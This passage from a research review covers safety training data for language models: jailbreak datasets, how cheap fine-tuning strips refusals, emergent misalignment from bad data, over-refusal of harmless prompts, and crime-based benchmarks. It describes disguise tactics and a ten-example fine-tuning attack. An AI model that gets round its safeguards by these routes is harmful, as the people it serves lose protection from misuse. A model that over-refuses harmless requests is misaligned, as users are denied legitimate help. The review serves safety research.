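| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | Plain harmless prompts rewritten in the same way | Helpful answer |

The team drew the disguises from nearly 17,000 prompts in real conversations, all of which had elicited harmful answers from a model with light safety training. With GPT-4's help, they found 5,688 distinct jailbreak tactics in these prompts, such as hiding a request in a joke or putting a content warning before it. Each disguised prompt combines two to seven tactics.

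*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related set, WildGuardMix, with 86,759 training items and a separate test set labelled by people. It was built to train the WildGuard classifier, which has to recognise both refusals and compliance, so most of the answers in the set come in pairs, one refusing a prompt and one complying with it. A developer who uses the set to fine-tune an assistant must keep only the appropriate answer from each pair. Otherwise the assistant would also learn from compliant answers to more than 10,000 harmful prompts.

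GPT-4 checked the labels. People then checked a sample of 500 and agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of refusal labels but only 82% of labels for whether an answer was harmful. Even a carefully built dataset can therefore contain many debatable examples.

WildGuardMix divides harmful prompts into 13 categories in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. There is no separate group for crime, so a request for help with fraud would presumably count as malicious use, and a request for someone's therapy records would fall under privacy. WildJailbreak's 13 categories draw on the same earlier taxonomy. With so few categories, a dataset can cover all of them and still have few or no examples of a particular crime, such as poaching or embezzlement.

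### What each kind of example contributes

To test WildJailbreak, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples, after using a keyword filter to remove refusals. They then trained other copies with different safety examples added. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) for harmful prompts and refusal rates for harmless ones.

| Safety examples added | ASR, plain requests (%) | ASR, disguised requests (%) | Plain harmless prompts refused (%) | Disguised harmless prompts refused (%) |
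|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Older public safety sets | 66.0 | 67.7 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |

Leaving out the harmless examples made little difference to how often the model refused harmless requests in plain prompts, but it refused disguised ones much more often, turning down more than half of them. The model had apparently learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what the prompt asked for.

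Training on plain requests gave little protection against disguised ones. The disguised test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so the 1.7% figure probably overstates how well the model would resist unfamiliar jailbreaks. On a separate set of human-written jailbreaks, the rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%.

Adding older public safety sets raised the attack success rate on plain requests. The researchers suggest that this is because those sets were mostly designed for preference training, where the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative and may still be a poor model answer on its own. The general examples had a similar problem before filtering, since some answers began with a refusal and then complied. Xiao and Aranguri's apparently mislabelled preference pairs are another example of safety data that trains the wrong behaviour.

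Even with no added safety examples, the model refused 79.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts. This fits the evidence that base models can already refuse, though the keyword filter may have missed some refusals. In a smaller experiment with 150,000 general examples, adding 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly.

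### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Even benign fine-tuning, such as training a finished assistant on mathematics, can weaken its refusals.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken refusals in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Ten examples with no toxic content, designed to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect. Ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusals, though less severely.

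The researchers offer two possible explanations: the model forgets its safety training, or learning to be more helpful conflicts with learning to avoid harm. Both are possible because of what fine-tuning optimises. It looks for a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σ log P(answer | system prompt and user message; θ + Δθ)

The sum covers only the new examples, so if none of them is a refusal, the formula does not penalise a change that makes refusals less likely.

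A small change in how answers begin could be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Suppose a model starts 95% of its answers to harmful requests with an apology and the other 5% with "Sure". It refuses 99% of the time after an apology and 20% of the time after "Sure", so its overall refusal rate is about 95%. If training on mathematics raises the share of answers starting with "Sure" to 30%, the refusal rate falls to about 75%, although the model has learned nothing about crime. It may still recognise the request as harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can retain this information after their refusals weaken.

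Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports tests of three models fine-tuned for one pass through Dolly, a general instruction dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of their answers to harmful requests was 0.300 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.204 for Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.224 for Qwen 2.5 32B. All three scores were substantially higher than before fine-tuning.

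The researchers also fine-tuned copies of these models after removing weights linked to harmful answers. These pruned copies scored 0.036, 0.083 and 0.153. Benign fine-tuning therefore seems to release an ability the model already has, although pruning helped the largest model much less. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics also made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful data did more damage.

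Changes to pretraining can make refusals more durable. Developers can also mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, as Minder and colleagues did successfully with their chemistry lessons.

### How much bad data a model can tolerate

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about finance, health, law and computer code. Each mixture had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The incorrect answers were either obviously or subtly wrong, except in code, where all the errors were obvious. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions on the same subject.

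The table gives the percentage of answers graded dangerous or harmful. They are calculated from the paper's raw counts because the rows for subtle errors in finance and health total only about 50 answers instead of 100.

| Correct examples (%) | Finance, obvious errors | Health, obvious errors | Law, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Health, subtle errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
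| 10 | 73 | 73 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 76 |
| 25 | 52 | 52 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dangerous answers became uncommon once half of the examples were correct, and almost disappeared when 75% were. For code, the paper reports dangerous and merely poor answers together. Their combined share fell from 49% when a tenth of the examples were correct to 10% when half were.

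The team also tested for emergent misalignment by asking questions unrelated to the training subject. When 10% of the training data was correct, between 22.5% and 46.5% of answers from the finance and law models were misaligned, but when 50% was correct, none were. Incorrect code never caused misalignment in this test, although Betley and colleagues had found that training on flawed code did.

Other parts of the paper are unreliable. Its table of misalignment in the health models repeats the finance figures exactly, so it gives no separate result for health. A column labelled "Alignment %" shows 0 for several models whose answers were nearly all good. The abstract describes a dramatic loss of performance from 10–25% incorrect data, but the results section calls the effect insignificant. The counts of dangerous answers support the results section.

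However, the quality of the answers fell. Before fine-tuning, 89 of GPT-4o's finance answers were graded excellent, compared with 16 after training on data that was 90% correct and 10% obviously wrong. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a model on entirely correct data; the "100% correct" point in their charts is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The loss may therefore come partly from the style of the new answers rather than the errors.

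The 50% threshold also doesn't apply to other kinds of bad data. Only half of Rosser and Lee's mixture was bad advice, yet it still caused misalignment. This may be partly because their harmless half did not contradict the bad advice, whereas the correct examples here covered the same subject as the incorrect ones. The two studies also used different models. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, changing 2% of the examples reversed most of a model's decisions.

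These thresholds also cover only bad advice given in answer to innocent questions, such as telling someone to pour water on burning oil, and not compliance with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with only ten harmful examples.

### The wording of a refusal

A typical refusal has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested which part causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the answers to the harmful requests.

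The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Harmful compliance is the share of MaliciousInstruct's 100 harmful requests that the model answered. False refusal is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model fully or partially refused.

| Form of the refusal | Llama, harmful compliance (%) | Llama, false refusal (%) | Mistral, harmful compliance (%) | Mistral, false refusal (%) |
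|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then explanation | 2 | 61 | 0 | 51 |
| Explanation, then statement | 4 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Statement only | 2 | 52 | 1 | 44 |
| Explanation only | 6 | 29 | 6 | 25 |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 5 | 20 | 8 | 17 |

Removing the stock statement halved false refusals in both models. Explanations that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, reduced them further. After training on the usual format, Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on explanations alone, it gave the steps but still discouraged the user from blowing up a house.

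Removing the statement slightly raised compliance with plain harmful requests, by four in 100 for Llama and six in 100 for Mistral. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, which seems fair on their four jailbreak tests. For Llama, average harmful compliance on those tests was 20% with explanations alone and 21% with the usual format. For Mistral, it was 15% and 16%. A developer worried about plain requests might still object to the increase.

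The researchers suggest that a stock opening teaches a model to react to individual words instead of the meaning of a request. To test this, they added the opening only to refusals of prompts containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with those containing "kill", "steal" or "drug" hardly changed. When the word was "kill", compliance fell only from 82% to 76%, or three prompts out of 50.

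Even an opening that wasn't a refusal increased false refusals. Starting every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" raised Llama's false refusal rate on XSTest from 29% to 56%. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 differently worded versions lowered the rate from 61% to 45%. A fixed opening evidently causes many of the false refusals, which fits the finding that the first words of an answer strongly influence whether a base model refuses.

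Models trained with Kim and Kim's 256 safety examples refused harmless prompts unusually often. The Llama 2 model trained on WildJailbreak refused only 8.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, although its training data included refusals. That data also included thousands of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which Kim and Kim's examples lacked. The two studies used different models and judges, but the wording of the examples may matter less when a training set contains many harmless prompts of this kind.

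### Tests based on real crimes

Standard tests cover few types of crime, so they can miss gaps in safety examples. Tseng and colleagues found that 41 of LJ-Bench's 76 crime types had little or no coverage in earlier tests. Human trafficking and embezzlement were absent. For each type, the team wrote 4 to 20 questions about preparation, timing and place, and ways to increase the harm.

In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a test called EVIL from court judgments in China and the United States. A language model turned the facts of each case into a first-person account, then added a request, such as asking how to carry out the act or excuse it afterwards. The test has 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence. An answer counts as safe if it gives no help with the unlawful purpose.

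| Model | Safe answers, Chinese cases (%) | Safe answers, US cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.7 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 65.5 | 58.0 |
| o3-mini | 60.4 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 3.1 | 33.1 | 46.1 |
| Magistral | 14.5 | 25.1 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score differently. Llama 3.1 had the highest overall safety rate, but mostly because it gave curt refusals. It offered a useful warning or lawful guidance in only about 1% of answers.

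GPT-4o was more likely to help users with a misleading defence for something they had already done than to help them carry out an offence. It was also less safe on non-violent crimes than on violent ones. Average safety rates across the models were below 60% for smuggling, drug offences and illegal gambling in both countries.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models may be less cautious about common minor offences than about violent crime because they are trained on news reports and online encyclopedias, which give violent crime more attention. The test scores are consistent with this explanation, but the same pattern could arise if the safety examples covered violence more thoroughly, or if developers deliberately allowed more discussion of minor offences.

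Scores can also differ when the pretraining text is the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave safe answers to US requests about ten percentage points more often with reasoning than without it. GPT-4o was a few percentage points less likely to answer a US request safely when added details identified the user as non-White.

The team tested the effect of safety data by fine-tuning Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 on public datasets, including WildGuardMix for the US cases. In three of the four combinations of model and country, supervised fine-tuning significantly lowered the safety rate. Preference training did somewhat better but did not consistently improve it. The safety datasets may have lacked examples resembling real cases. But the training mixtures also included general answers from UltraFeedback, so benign fine-tuning may have caused some of the decline.

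Only a data ablation that removed crime reporting from pretraining could show whether that reporting is responsible. A similar comparison could test the safety examples by fine-tuning the same base model separately on two datasets that differ only in whether they cover offences such as smuggling and illegal gambling.
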